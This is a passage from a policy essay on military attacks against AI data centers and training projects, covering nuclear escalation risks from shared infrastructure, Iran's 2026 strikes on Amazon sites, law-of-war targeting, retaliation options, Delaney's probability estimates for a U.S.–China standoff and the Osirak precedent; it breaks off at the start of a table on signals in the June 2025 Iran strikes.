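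The most sensitive systems are those for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and order nuclear use. James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) how a conventional attack on these systems could start a nuclear war that neither side intended. His main example is early warning satellites. American satellites that watch for nuclear launches also help defenses intercept conventional missiles, so China might attack them simply to get its conventional missiles through. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), Acton calls these "incidental attacks" because the damage to nuclear command is a side effect.

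### How a conventional attack can raise nuclear risk

*Crisis instability*, one of three dangers Acton describes, arises when the victim fears for its nuclear forces. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) says this mainly concerns China and Russia, which worry that the United States could destroy most of their nuclear weapons with conventional ones and intercept the rest. They might respond by moving mobile missiles out of their bases, and Washington might mistake this precaution for preparation to fire.

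In *misinterpreted warning*, the victim loses sensors or communications and concludes that a nuclear attack is about to follow. In the *damage-limitation window*, a president who is losing surveillance and communications might feel that he has to act while he still can, even if he doesn't think a nuclear attack is imminent. If a war turns nuclear, the United States plans to destroy as many enemy weapons as it can before they reach American soil, which takes excellent surveillance and communications. Acton later added a preface saying that he expects such an operation to fail, but he worries that leaders may not realize this.

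The Pentagon may be giving that plan less weight. *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Arms Control Association, 2026) cites an NBC News report that Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense in charge of a nuclear strategy review, wants to de-emphasize damage limitation, though not necessarily drop it.

Acton and his colleagues warn that a spy's access to command systems could cause the same fears, because the victim might take it for an attempt to disable those systems.

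Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject the theory. They call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, because leaders whose nuclear forces are in danger nearly always have other options, such as waiting or looking for a way to end the war. Nuclear powers have also used and threatened dual-capable weapons for decades, during the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and none of this led to nuclear use.

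That record is a good reason to doubt that a single attack would start a nuclear war, but it includes no long conventional war in which two great powers attacked each other's satellites and command centers. The logical objection is also weaker against misinterpreted warning, because a leader who believes that nuclear missiles are already on their way thinks the enemy has started a nuclear war, so he isn't deciding whether to start one.

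### What is known about shared AI computing

The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract that RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* puts at $9 billion. The contract covers unclassified, secret and top secret work. The least sensitive data can be stored in a commercial cloud alongside other customers' data, but secret and top secret data must stay on closed networks.

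The Intercept (2026) reports that Microsoft reserves two groups of data centers for the Pentagon, and that Amazon has similar ones in undisclosed places. So Jeremy Kahn (2026) is too sweeping when he writes, in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, that the contract runs on "the same commercial infrastructure that serves banks and ride-hailing apps". Google is a less clear case because the Pentagon uses both the company's public cloud and networks with no connection to the internet, and Google says that even top secret work can run in data centers it manages.

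The armed forces also use commercial AI models, although the details come from news reports. During the war with Iran that began in February 2026, they reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds* mentions reports that AI-assisted systems helped identify and prioritize about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Pentagon had recently labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", but according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to keep Claude in military systems for up to six months. This suggests the armed forces could not replace it quickly.

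A military that depends on a model does not necessarily depend on the data center that trained it. The Intercept reports that Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips in an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana. Destroying a site like that would delay the next model, but the armed forces could keep using the current one anywhere else it was running. However, a developer can use the same chips to train models one week and run them for customers the next, so an attacker watching from abroad might not know which use it would interrupt.

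Much less is public about China. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, but Reuters could not verify the claim. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the armed forces can run the models on their own computers and might lose nothing if an attacker bombed the company's computers. Any claim that a particular Chinese training cluster also serves the military is mostly conjecture for now.

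It is easier to document that military and civilian users share power and fiber in general than to show that they do at a particular site. American bases buy most of their electricity from the public grid, and the armed forces lease long-distance fiber from telecommunications companies. The armed forces also have backups. The US Army, for example, wants its critical missions to be able to run for 14 days without outside power. A blackout would therefore cut off an important military network only if its backups also failed.

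The evidence of dependence on AI computing is weakest for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that he knew of no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. He is more worried about the systems around NC3. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many ordinary military networks and sensors supply them with information. AI in those networks could influence a nuclear decision without the president knowing.

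In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*. The promise does not cover which computers prepare the information for those decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they are confident their nuclear forces would survive an attack. If so, China has more reason than the United States to bring AI into early warning, though this is an inference, not evidence that it has done so.

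It is therefore a guess that bombing an American training cluster would leave the president without warning of a nuclear attack. An attack on a data center that runs the models could more plausibly deprive officers of an analysis tool they had come to rely on, perhaps during a crisis.

### Iran's reasons for attacking Amazon in Bahrain

After Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centers in March 2026, Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. As Just Security points out, the law of war requires a state to establish what a building is used for before striking it. Amazon said only that a drone had hit close to the Bahrain site, so Iran may not have been aiming at it.

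Iran's Revolutionary Guards gave different reasons for later attacks. Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reports that they described one as revenge for assassinations. In July, according to NDTV, they cited the American strike on Iran's unfinished nuclear plant and also called the target an "intelligence data centre" with a major role in informing the American military. A state can attack out of revenge and still pick a target for its military value. But Iran would also have had reasons to hit a purely civilian data center. RUSI suggests that it wanted to hurt America's Gulf allies and use up their air defenses.

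Some evidence supports the claim of military use. Amazon is a Pentagon contractor, the armed forces reportedly used an AI model during the war that runs on Amazon's cloud, and the US Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters in Bahrain. Computers near a battlefield also respond faster to forces there than computers in Virginia do. Just Security therefore argues that if the military used these sites at all, it more likely used them to run AI than to store data.

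The main evidence against Iran's claim that the Bahrain site worked for the American military is a Pentagon rule. It requires cloud contractors to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on the Pentagon's own premises unless an official authorizes an exception, and nobody has reported an exception for the Gulf. Just Security doubts that the military would trust these sites with its most sensitive operations. Amazon has declined to comment on the claim, and no public evidence shows that the attacks interrupted any American military work. The Bahrain site may have done some work for the armed forces, but Iran has not proved it.

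In wartime, a state may attack a building that makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the building as civilian. The particular building has to be in military use or about to be, so a contract with the Pentagon is not enough. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that past training isn't enough either. A data center could be a lawful target while it is training a model for use in military operations, but that work would not make it a target a year after it finished.

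The dominant view is that if part of a building qualifies as a military objective, the whole building does. The United States and Israel also hold that an attacker need not count damage to the civilian parts of that building when judging whether the harm is excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees. The American reading would give an enemy considerable freedom to bomb American data centers, since a few racks of military servers could expose a whole building to attack even if it mostly serves banks and hospitals.

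These rules govern how states fight once they are at war, so they wouldn't make it lawful to start a war by bombing a rival's AI project. Still, an attacker could point to the project's military customers to justify its choice of target, and the victim would then have more reason to see the strike as an attack on its armed forces.

The Iran war also showed how quickly the list of targets can grow. On March 11, a strike hit a Tehran data center linked to Bank Sepah that held salary records for the Revolutionary Guards and the army, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. The same day, a semi-official Iranian news agency named dozens of sites in the region belonging to Microsoft, Google and others as suitable targets. Iran's military command said its legitimate targets were expanding because the conflict had become an "infrastructure war", NDTV reports.

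### When a non-nuclear attack could bring a nuclear reply

American policy leaves this possibility open. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure, or on nuclear forces, their command and control, or warning systems. In March 2026 Colby told senators that this policy was "very good" and that he planned no new formal posture review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* reports that he is using a less formal strategy review to look for limited nuclear options that might help manage escalation.

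A regional blackout or a much smaller attack that happened to disable nuclear command might count as an extreme circumstance. Acton thinks the threat of nuclear retaliation for attacks on command systems is disproportionate and that rivals may dismiss it as bluster. They would have even more reason to dismiss it if their attack had plainly been aimed at something else.

Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 version required a threat to the state's existence. Two other conditions matter for attacks on AI. One is enemy action against critical state or military infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response. The other is reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have taken off in a mass attack and crossed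 the Russian border. An attacker that sent hundreds of drones against Russian data centers could meet the second condition even if it hit no nuclear targets.

China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and repeated the pledge in an arms control paper in November 2025. Acton, Li and Zhao found that nearly all Chinese analysts trusted the pledge, while foreign officials and experts were more skeptical, partly because they wondered whether China would keep it after a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. Some Chinese strategists have proposed an exception for that case, but the government has never adopted one. In 2023 the Pentagon judged that China would probably consider a nuclear strike if a conventional attack threatened its nuclear forces or their command, or had effects comparable to those of a nuclear strike.

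The United States and Russia name damage to nuclear command systems as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon expects the same of China. An attacker should therefore worry less about the AI project's importance than about what else depends on the same building, cable or power plant.

### One power plant with two customers

Suppose the United States fires conventional cruise missiles at a gas-fired power plant in China to stop a training cluster that it believes is close to an intelligence recursion. American planners don't know that the plant also supplies a relay station on a military network. The station's backup generators fail to start. The network serves a missile base responsible for both nuclear and conventional missile brigades, as Acton and his colleagues note some Chinese bases are. This scenario is invented, including the shared plant.

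| Event | What Washington sees | What Beijing sees | Fact that would prevent the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles hit the plant | Its chosen target in flames | An American attack on the homeland, for reasons still unclear | The Americans chose the plant because it supplies the AI cluster |
| The power fails | The cluster goes dark, as planned | The cluster goes dark and the missile base stops answering | The relay station's own generators failed, and the Americans did not know it was there |
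| China moves its mobile missiles | Launchers leaving a base that has nuclear weapons | A precaution to keep its forces safe | Nobody has ordered the missiles to fire |
| The United States puts bombers on alert | A precaution against those missiles | Signs that a bigger attack is coming | Washington has planned no second strike |

By the last row, each government is reacting to steps the other considers precautions, and the AI project hardly matters. The scenario follows Acton's account of crisis instability. The danger comes from how Washington interprets the moving launchers, so it exists even if China keeps its no-first-use pledge.

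China could discover some of the missing facts by itself. Its engineers could trace the silence to the generators within hours, and its commanders could try to reach the base by radio or satellite. If the nuclear brigade answered, the commanders would know they still controlled it, which is probably the fact that would calm them most. An accident in October 2010 illustrates the value of a second channel. A hardware fault cut off normal communication with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about an hour, but the Air Force said it could still have controlled them by other means. No crisis followed, although this happened in peacetime, when no missiles were hitting American soil.

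Engineers in Beijing could not determine what American planners had known or what the United States would do next. The planners could have prevented the problem by learning what else the plant supplied, but military wiring is secret, and spying on that network before the strike could itself have looked like preparation for war.

This chain of events is unlikely after any one strike because it requires a shared power plant, a failed backup, a nuclear unit on the affected network, and leaders who assume the worst. But bombing several power plants, as an attacker seeking a long delay might have to, would create more chances for it to happen.

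If the United States were the victim, it would be less likely to fear losing its nuclear forces. Acton and his colleagues think the country has little reason, for now, to worry that China or Russia could disarm it. A blackout that cut off an early-warning radar's communications would be more dangerous, because American officers might conclude that someone wanted to hide a missile launch.

### Separate facilities and declared exclusions

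The obvious remedy is to separate the systems. Just Security notes that states must already take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks on military targets, and lists three options for data centers. A state can keep military work out of commercial data centers, as South Korea did when it built a data center for its defense ministry. It can rent commercial equipment but house it separately, as with the self-contained modules Amazon supplies to the Pentagon. Or it can at least avoid mixing military work with critical civilian data, such as health and banking records.

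A military that keeps its computing separate from commercial data centers loses access to the best computing. Israel has argued that commercial clouds give it advanced chips that it could not get from government data centers alone. If AI companies own most of the world's advanced chips, armed forces that want the latest models may have to use the companies' data centers or persuade the companies to build more.

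Separating military from civilian computing also helps an enemy choose targets. A data center known to serve only the armed forces is clearly a lawful target in war, and attacking it doesn't risk destroying civilian data such as hospital records. Acton and his colleagues doubt that China wants to separate its nuclear and conventional forces, since mixing them may deter the United States from attacking the conventional ones. A government might likewise put some of its military computing next to its leading AI project to deter rivals from bombing either.

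That objection is weaker than it first appears, because an enemy can already find the largest commercial data centers. Mixing military work with commercial work hides the military work without hiding the building. The Intercept compares the spread of data centers to how the United States placed nuclear missiles in thinly populated states, where they would draw Soviet warheads away from cities. Military data centers in remote places might draw attacks away from cities in the same way, and the armed forces could give them better air defenses than any cloud company has.

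Separating AI computing from military systems could make an attack on it more likely, because a rival that knew a training cluster shared nothing with the armed forces could bomb it with less risk of nuclear escalation. A state that wants to protect its AI project may therefore prefer some ambiguity about whether the systems are separate. But the overlap deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. In the power plant scenario, the overlap was secret, so it caused confusion without deterring anyone.

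States could also declare certain systems off limits. Acton has suggested a norm against any cyber interference with command and warning systems, though he thinks it would be very hard to define and implement. India and Pakistan made a simpler agreement in 1988, when they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992, even during severe crises. Power plants and cables that serve NC3 would be harder to list, because the list would also show a rival how to cut off the nuclear forces that depend on them.

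A promise that a particular data center does no military work would be easier to make but hard to check. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud companies may not know what their customers are running. Software can also be moved to another data center in minutes, so an inspector's report could be out of date the same day.

Acton and his colleagues have more confidence in steps that each government can take alone, such as warning its leaders that an attack on shared systems may have a purpose unrelated to nuclear weapons. They found little concern in China or Russia about inadvertent escalation, and thought this lack of concern made it more likely, because leaders who rule out accidents will interpret ambiguous events in the worst light. A government could also give its nuclear command its own power supply and a second line of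 communication. This remedy requires the least trust because it works whether or not the rival believes it has been done, but it doesn't make the AI data center any safer to attack in other respects.

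## How an attacked state may retaliate

Even if a government knows who attacked its AI project and why, every response may have a serious drawback. It can absorb the loss, negotiate, attack the rival's AI projects, respond in another field, use military force, or rebuild out of the rival's reach. It can also combine these, for example by rebuilding during talks. The following table lists inferences about what each choice might lead to.

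| Response | When it is attractive | What the first attacker would probably do next |
|---|---|---|
| Absorb the loss | The damage is small or secret, or its author uncertain | Stop if the project has stalled, otherwise attack again |
| Negotiate | The victim cannot protect its project, and the attacker would accept limits on its own | Demand inspections, and keep its means of attack in case the talks fail |
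| Attack the rival's AI projects | The rival values them and the victim can reach them | Repair and protect its sites, then hit the victim's AI again |
| Respond elsewhere (trade, finance, satellites, proxies) | The rival has little AI to lose, or the victim is stronger in another field | Reply in that field, or in one where it has the advantage |
| Strike militarily | The attack killed people or looked like the start of a war | Put its forces on alert, then strike back or seek a ceasefire |
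| Rebuild faster and in secret | The victim has money, chips and skilled staff, and its leaders now want the project more | Search for the new sites, and attack sooner next time |

A state attacked on the lower rungs has easy options between absorbing the loss and going to war. In a comment on Delaney's essay, a reader argues that sabotage lets a state retaliate in a controlled way. A president under pressure from hawks could step up cyber operations already under way, which is simpler and more discreet than a missile strike. The reader expects a few years of persistent, low-level sabotage between the United States and China. Iran responded to Stuxnet by building up its own hacking forces, which makes this plausible, though Iran had no way to match its attackers by other means.

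### Why a laggard has less to lose

Retaliation in kind may be a poor deterrent if the attacker is behind in AI, even though it seems proportionate. Suppose the leading state is 12 months from a system its rival fears, and the rival is 24 months from building its own. If the rival delays the leader by a year and the leader then does the same to the rival, the rival has still delayed the system it fears by a year.

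| | Leader's remaining time | Laggard's remaining time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| After the laggard's attack | 24 months | 24 months | None |
| After equal retaliation | 24 months | 36 months | 12 months |

The leader has recovered its advantage, which may be reason enough to retaliate. But the laggard is no further behind than when it started, and the system it fears has been delayed by a year. If the laggard expected this exchange, the threat of retaliation gave it little reason to hold back. A state with no serious AI project has even less to lose. Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete.

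In the example, both sides recover equally quickly, but export controls would make it harder for China to replace its best chips. If the same attack set China back two years, it would end up 24 months behind instead of 12. American retaliation in kind could therefore hurt China considerably, but would barely affect Russia.

An attacked state that can't do enough damage to the attacker's AI will look for something the attacker values more, such as its banks, exports or armed forces. This is called horizontal escalation. It makes the conflict harder to contain because there is no obvious way to compare, for example, a ruined training run with a frozen bank account, so the two sides may disagree about what counts as an equal response.

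### What the United States, China and Russia could target

If China sabotaged an American AI project, Washington could cut Chinese banks off from dollar payments or freeze some of the Chinese government's assets, which include hundreds of billions of dollars in US government debt. Beijing could then restrict rare earth exports, as it did in the 2025 trade dispute, and each side would be using its strongest economic measure.

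If the United States attacked a Chinese AI project, China would have good reason to respond in kind, because American companies have invested more in AI than their Chinese competitors have, and American share prices depend heavily on it. China would struggle to hit the continental United States with conventional missiles, so it would probably use hackers or attack American-owned data centers in Asia. Attacking the data centers would involve the countries that host them.

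Russia could attack either country's AI projects with little fear of retaliation against its own. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, so they have fewer economic penalties left to threaten. A U.S. president who wanted to punish Moscow might send more weapons to Ukraine, or order cyberattacks on Russian oil exports or power stations. Russia is much less likely to be attacked itself, because no rival sees its AI projects as a threat.

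Iran's conduct in 2026 shows how a state with little AI of its own can retaliate. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers as retaliation for a bombing campaign that had nothing to do with cloud computing. Hackers outside Iran's armed forces also helped. According to IBTimes UK's *Hack Back*, more than 60 pro-Iranian groups claimed cyberattacks after the war began. One of them, Handala, which has links to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed an attack that wiped nearly 80,000 devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, and disrupted hospital equipment in several states.

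In an interview that CNN broadcast on November 30, Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, threatened to hit AI data centers if President Trump restarted the war. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his prediction that the American capital market would "suffer a massive collapse". He apparently chose these targets for the financial damage. *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* (Tom's Hardware) notes that Iran cannot reach American soil with the methods it has used in the region, so he probably meant sites in the Middle East.

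Military retaliation becomes more likely if the first attack causes deaths. *The Begin Doctrine*, a paper from the Israeli security institute INSS, reviews Israel's policy of destroying hostile states' nuclear programs before they produce a bomb. It warns that the attacked state could respond with anything from missile fire to all-out war, particularly if it shares a border with the attacker. The United States and China share no border, but their forces operate close together around Taiwan and Japan, where either side could respond within hours.

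### Delaney's estimate that the United States would back down

Delaney has tried to quantify how such a confrontation might end. He makes three claims, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true.

1. China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, meaning that the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power. He gives this about 70 percent.
2. China will then attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. He gives this about 60 percent.
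3. The United States will then back down instead of risking a world war. He gives this about 60 percent as well.

Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252) that MAIM works as a prediction, meaning that China would stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The same numbers imply three other outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
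| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not attack effectively | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | About 17% |
| China attacks effectively and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | About 25% |

On these figures, an effective Chinese attack has a 42 percent chance of happening, and the United States continues its project in two out of five such cases, a combined chance of about 17 percent. The risk of war could be lower than that, because the United States could continue without fighting, or higher, because an attack that delayed the project by only a month could still provoke American retaliation. The calculation also leaves out the case in which the threat of attack persuades the United States not to race, although Delaney counts that as a success for MAIM.

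Delaney says that he treats the claims as "largely independent", but he does not need to if 60 percent is his estimate for the third claim given that China has already attacked. Multiplying the probabilities is then correct however closely the claims are connected. But he may have judged each claim by itself, which could make the result wrong because China is more likely to attack in some situations than in others. For example, he notes that China may be less willing to attack if it expects the United States to escalate strongly.

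Suppose the next American president is equally likely to be cautious or combative. A cautious president would back down with 90 percent probability and a combative one with 30 percent, which averages to Delaney's 60 percent. If China can tell which one it faces, it might attack the cautious president with 90 percent probability and the combative one with 30 percent, which also averages 60 percent. Most attacks would then meet a president who backs down, and the overall figure would rise from 25 to about 32 percent. But China might instead attack the combative president more often because it fears him more. Reversing the two attack probabilities would lower the figure to about 19 percent.

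These are personal judgments, and other people's differ widely. The reader who expects low-level sabotage puts the three claims at 90, 95 and 70 percent if milder attacks are included. Multiplying these gives about 60 percent, but the reader warns that the claims are very highly correlated. Another reader doubts the first claim because Chinese technology executives could always assure the country's leaders that they were only slightly behind.

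### Reasons for backing down and for carrying on

Delaney expects the United States to back down mainly because Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. A settlement that left both countries powerful would also satisfy most American aims, and China could make such a settlement easier to reach by limiting its own AI. He thinks China would probably provoke escalation if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

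Recent politics gives some support to his view of the public. Landymore reports a poll in which 57 percent of Americans thought AI was bad for society. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters backed all but one of 41 local measures to restrict data centers. After Rezaei's threat, some people on social media jokingly sent Iran the addresses of data centers near their homes. But someone who objects to a data center's noise or electricity use might still demand revenge if a foreign state blew it up. Most Americans opposed entering World War II until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

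Delaney also gives reasons why Washington might carry on. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might think it was bluffing. They might expect to continue the project in protected underground sites or by spreading training across many places. Hawks could present any concession as weakness, though a president could partly avoid this by saying he was slowing down because of his own safety concerns. Wildeford and Delaney add that domestic politics could prevent a sensible settlement through fear of appearing to give in to blackmail, or force a bad one through antiwar feeling.

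### Iraq after the Osirak strike

Iraq's response to Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor is the best-documented case of a state rebuilding in secret. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the strike set off a covert nuclear weapons program that had not existed before. The strike also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, but ten years after the strike Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

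In her account, Osirak was never meant to produce plutonium for weapons. Iraq wanted the experience it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor without inspections. After the raid, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the same nuclear complex, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The article cites the raid as an example of what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the "preventive war paradox", in which a militarily successful attack leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

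Defenders of Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor reply that Iraq never got the bomb. France did not replace the reactor, and Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli air force commander who had overseen the raid for making the American campaign "much easier". Hal Brands and David Palkki found in captured Iraqi records that even before the strike, Saddam was discussing how nuclear weapons would help him fight Israel. He might therefore have started a weapons program even if Israel had not attacked, perhaps using Osirak.

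Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor may have both removed one route to a bomb and made Iraq try harder on another. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed stopped the second effort, but Israel could not have counted on either. An attacker that wants to stop an AI project permanently would similarly need a plan for the time it gains.

Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. A state that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding costs too much. One that has mastered the technology can rebuild sooner, and its officials and scientists have more reason to insist on it. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, since there are few cases to test it on. The United States and China both have advanced AI programs, with experienced engineers, plenty of money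 and copies of their models. If the hypothesis also applies to AI, an attack on either country would be more likely to make it try harder than give up.

Unlike Iraq's program, a hidden AI project would have to compete with rivals that were still training models in the open, and it would need huge amounts of electricity and recent chips. A state that hid its project might lose the lead it was trying to protect. But the same reader of Delaney's essay expects secrecy to become easier, because training methods are improving about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $4 million in five years, and a state could hide it almost anywhere.

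Secrecy would also deprive the attacker of information. Braut-Hegghammer warns that a strike can create false confidence abroad while the program continues in secret. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors. A state that bombed an AI project might likewise know less about the next project.

### Threatening retaliation in advance

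A state might prevent the first attack by announcing how it would respond. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, propose that the United States adopt such a policy for the theft or sabotage of its AI. They consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, who put a national deterrence strategy among the ten most important priorities. According to the paper, the government has made no clear commitments about protecting privately owned AI, so an adversary might reasonably think it could attack at acceptable risk.

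One proposal has two parts. A detailed, mostly classified policy would tell American officials how to respond to different acts, such as stealing weights, sabotaging data centers or coercing staff. A shorter public statement would be kept vague so that it does not limit a president's options. The proposal gives sanctions and diplomatic penalties as examples of possible responses. It also warns that naming AI systems as strategic assets could show an enemy what is valuable and vulnerable.

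The US government has moved only a little in this direction. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises to secure AI data centers and says, "We will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm." But it does not say how the United States would respond to an attack on a data center. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean* welcomes the warning to adversaries but calls the document more a statement of goals than a strategy.

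China's government has made a more specific threat, but over economic pressure. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale "distillation", which means training their models on the answers of American ones. The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* reports that the ministry promised firm countermeasures if Washington used the accusation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. The Global Times responded to the CNAS paper on strikes by writing that China "will not let this fantasy succeed", but that statement is not official policy and does not describe what China would do.

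Wildeford and Delaney describe a much harsher option, in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation and hides how far its AI has advanced. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than a MAIM standoff without agreed red lines. However, few rivals would believe the threat on the lower rungs of the ladder. The United States could credibly threaten war over a missile strike on its soil, but probably not over a corrupted training run.

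A government that promises to punish attacks on its AI projects will find it harder to defend its own right to attack a rival's. In its strategy, the White House promises consequences for America's attackers but also boasts that American cyber operators supported an operation "to obliterate Iran's nuclear infrastructure". If Washington declared that sabotaging an AI project justified severe retaliation, Beijing could claim the same right after an American attack. If both threats were believable, neither state could safely sabotage even a dangerous project, and MAIM would no longer work as a deterrent.

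Washington could exempt attacks on destabilizing projects from retaliation, but no government will admit that its own project is destabilizing. It could instead promise to retaliate for attacks that kill people or damage public services, and say nothing about covert sabotage. This would protect the most important threshold while leaving both sides free to interfere with each other's training runs. But Beijing would also see less risk in covert sabotage, so American developers would face more of it.

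## Signaling that an attack has limited aims

A state that bombs a rival's data center may want only to stop one project, but the rival's leaders can't be sure of that. They have a few hours to decide whether the attack is over or whether a second wave will hit their airfields and command posts. If they wait and a second wave comes, they may lose their aircraft on the ground. If they scatter their forces and prepare to fire, the attacker may expect a counterattack and strike again.

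The attacker has to convince the rival that more attacks will follow if the project continues and that none will follow if it stops. Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the threat "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it comes with the implied assurance "And if you stop I won't."

Suppose the victim puts the chance of another attack at p if it continues and at q if it stops. Another attack would cost it L, and the project is worth V to it. Stopping is the better choice when

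(p − q) × L > V

A government that is sure of being attacked anyway gains nothing by stopping its project. If the victim values its project half as much as avoiding another attack, it will stop only when p, the chance of attack if it continues, exceeds q, the chance if it stops, by more than 50 percentage points. A victim that puts p at 90 percent and q at 20 percent will give way. If the attacker then sends more bombers to the region and the estimates rise to 95 and 50 percent, the victim will carry on because the gap has shrunk to 45 points, even though an attack now seems more likely either way.

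### What makes a signal believable

A signal of restraint is more convincing the more it would hurt a state that was planning a larger war. An attacker can send such a signal by sparing radars and air defenses. Air campaigns usually begin with these targets, because an attacker that spares them loses more aircraft later. On May 7, 2025, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, called the attack "non-escalatory" and said it had hit no military facilities. India's defense attaché in Indonesia later said that India had lost some aircraft because its political leaders had ruled out attacking Pakistan's bases and air defenses, though the Indian embassy complained that the press had taken him out of context. Pakistan retaliated despite India's restraint, and by the fourth day the two countries were attacking each other's air bases. They then agreed to a ceasefire.

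An attacker that warns people to evacuate gives up surprise, which is a large sacrifice if the target can be moved but a small one if the attacker mainly wants to destroy the chips in a data center. Engineers could copy the model weights in the time an evacuation takes, but they could not remove the chips. The warning would save lives and remove one reason for revenge, but because the attacker would give up so little, it would be weak evidence of limited aims.

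Visibly holding forces back is stronger evidence of limited aims, provided the victim's satellites and radars still work well enough to detect them. But the attacker needs those forces to make its threat believable, and it will want them on alert in case the victim hits back. The victim would have trouble telling whether bombers on alert are meant to deter retaliation or to carry out a second wave of strikes.

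The easiest way for an attacker to signal limited aims is to state them. A private message lets both governments avoid public humiliation, but a state planning a larger war would send one too. A public promise is harder to break, unless the leader's supporters want him to break it. A mediator can carry messages quickly and vouch for them at the risk of its own reputation, though it can't stop either side from attacking again. Silence can also convey restraint if the victim stays quiet too, as happened after Israel bombed the Syrian reactor.

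An attacker can also restrain its own AI project. Of these signals, only this one addresses the reason for the attack. A state that destroys a rival's cluster and keeps its own running appears to be seeking dominance, however carefully it chose its target. To be convincing, a pause in its own project would have to be visible and hard to reverse. Foreign satellites could confirm that the state's best-known data center had shut down, but the state could still be training at a site they had not found.

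### Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025. Nine days later the United States struck three Iranian nuclear sites, and the next day Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. The United States and Iran both sent most of the signals above.

| Signal | The American strikes, June 22 | Iran's reply, June 23 |
|---|---|---|
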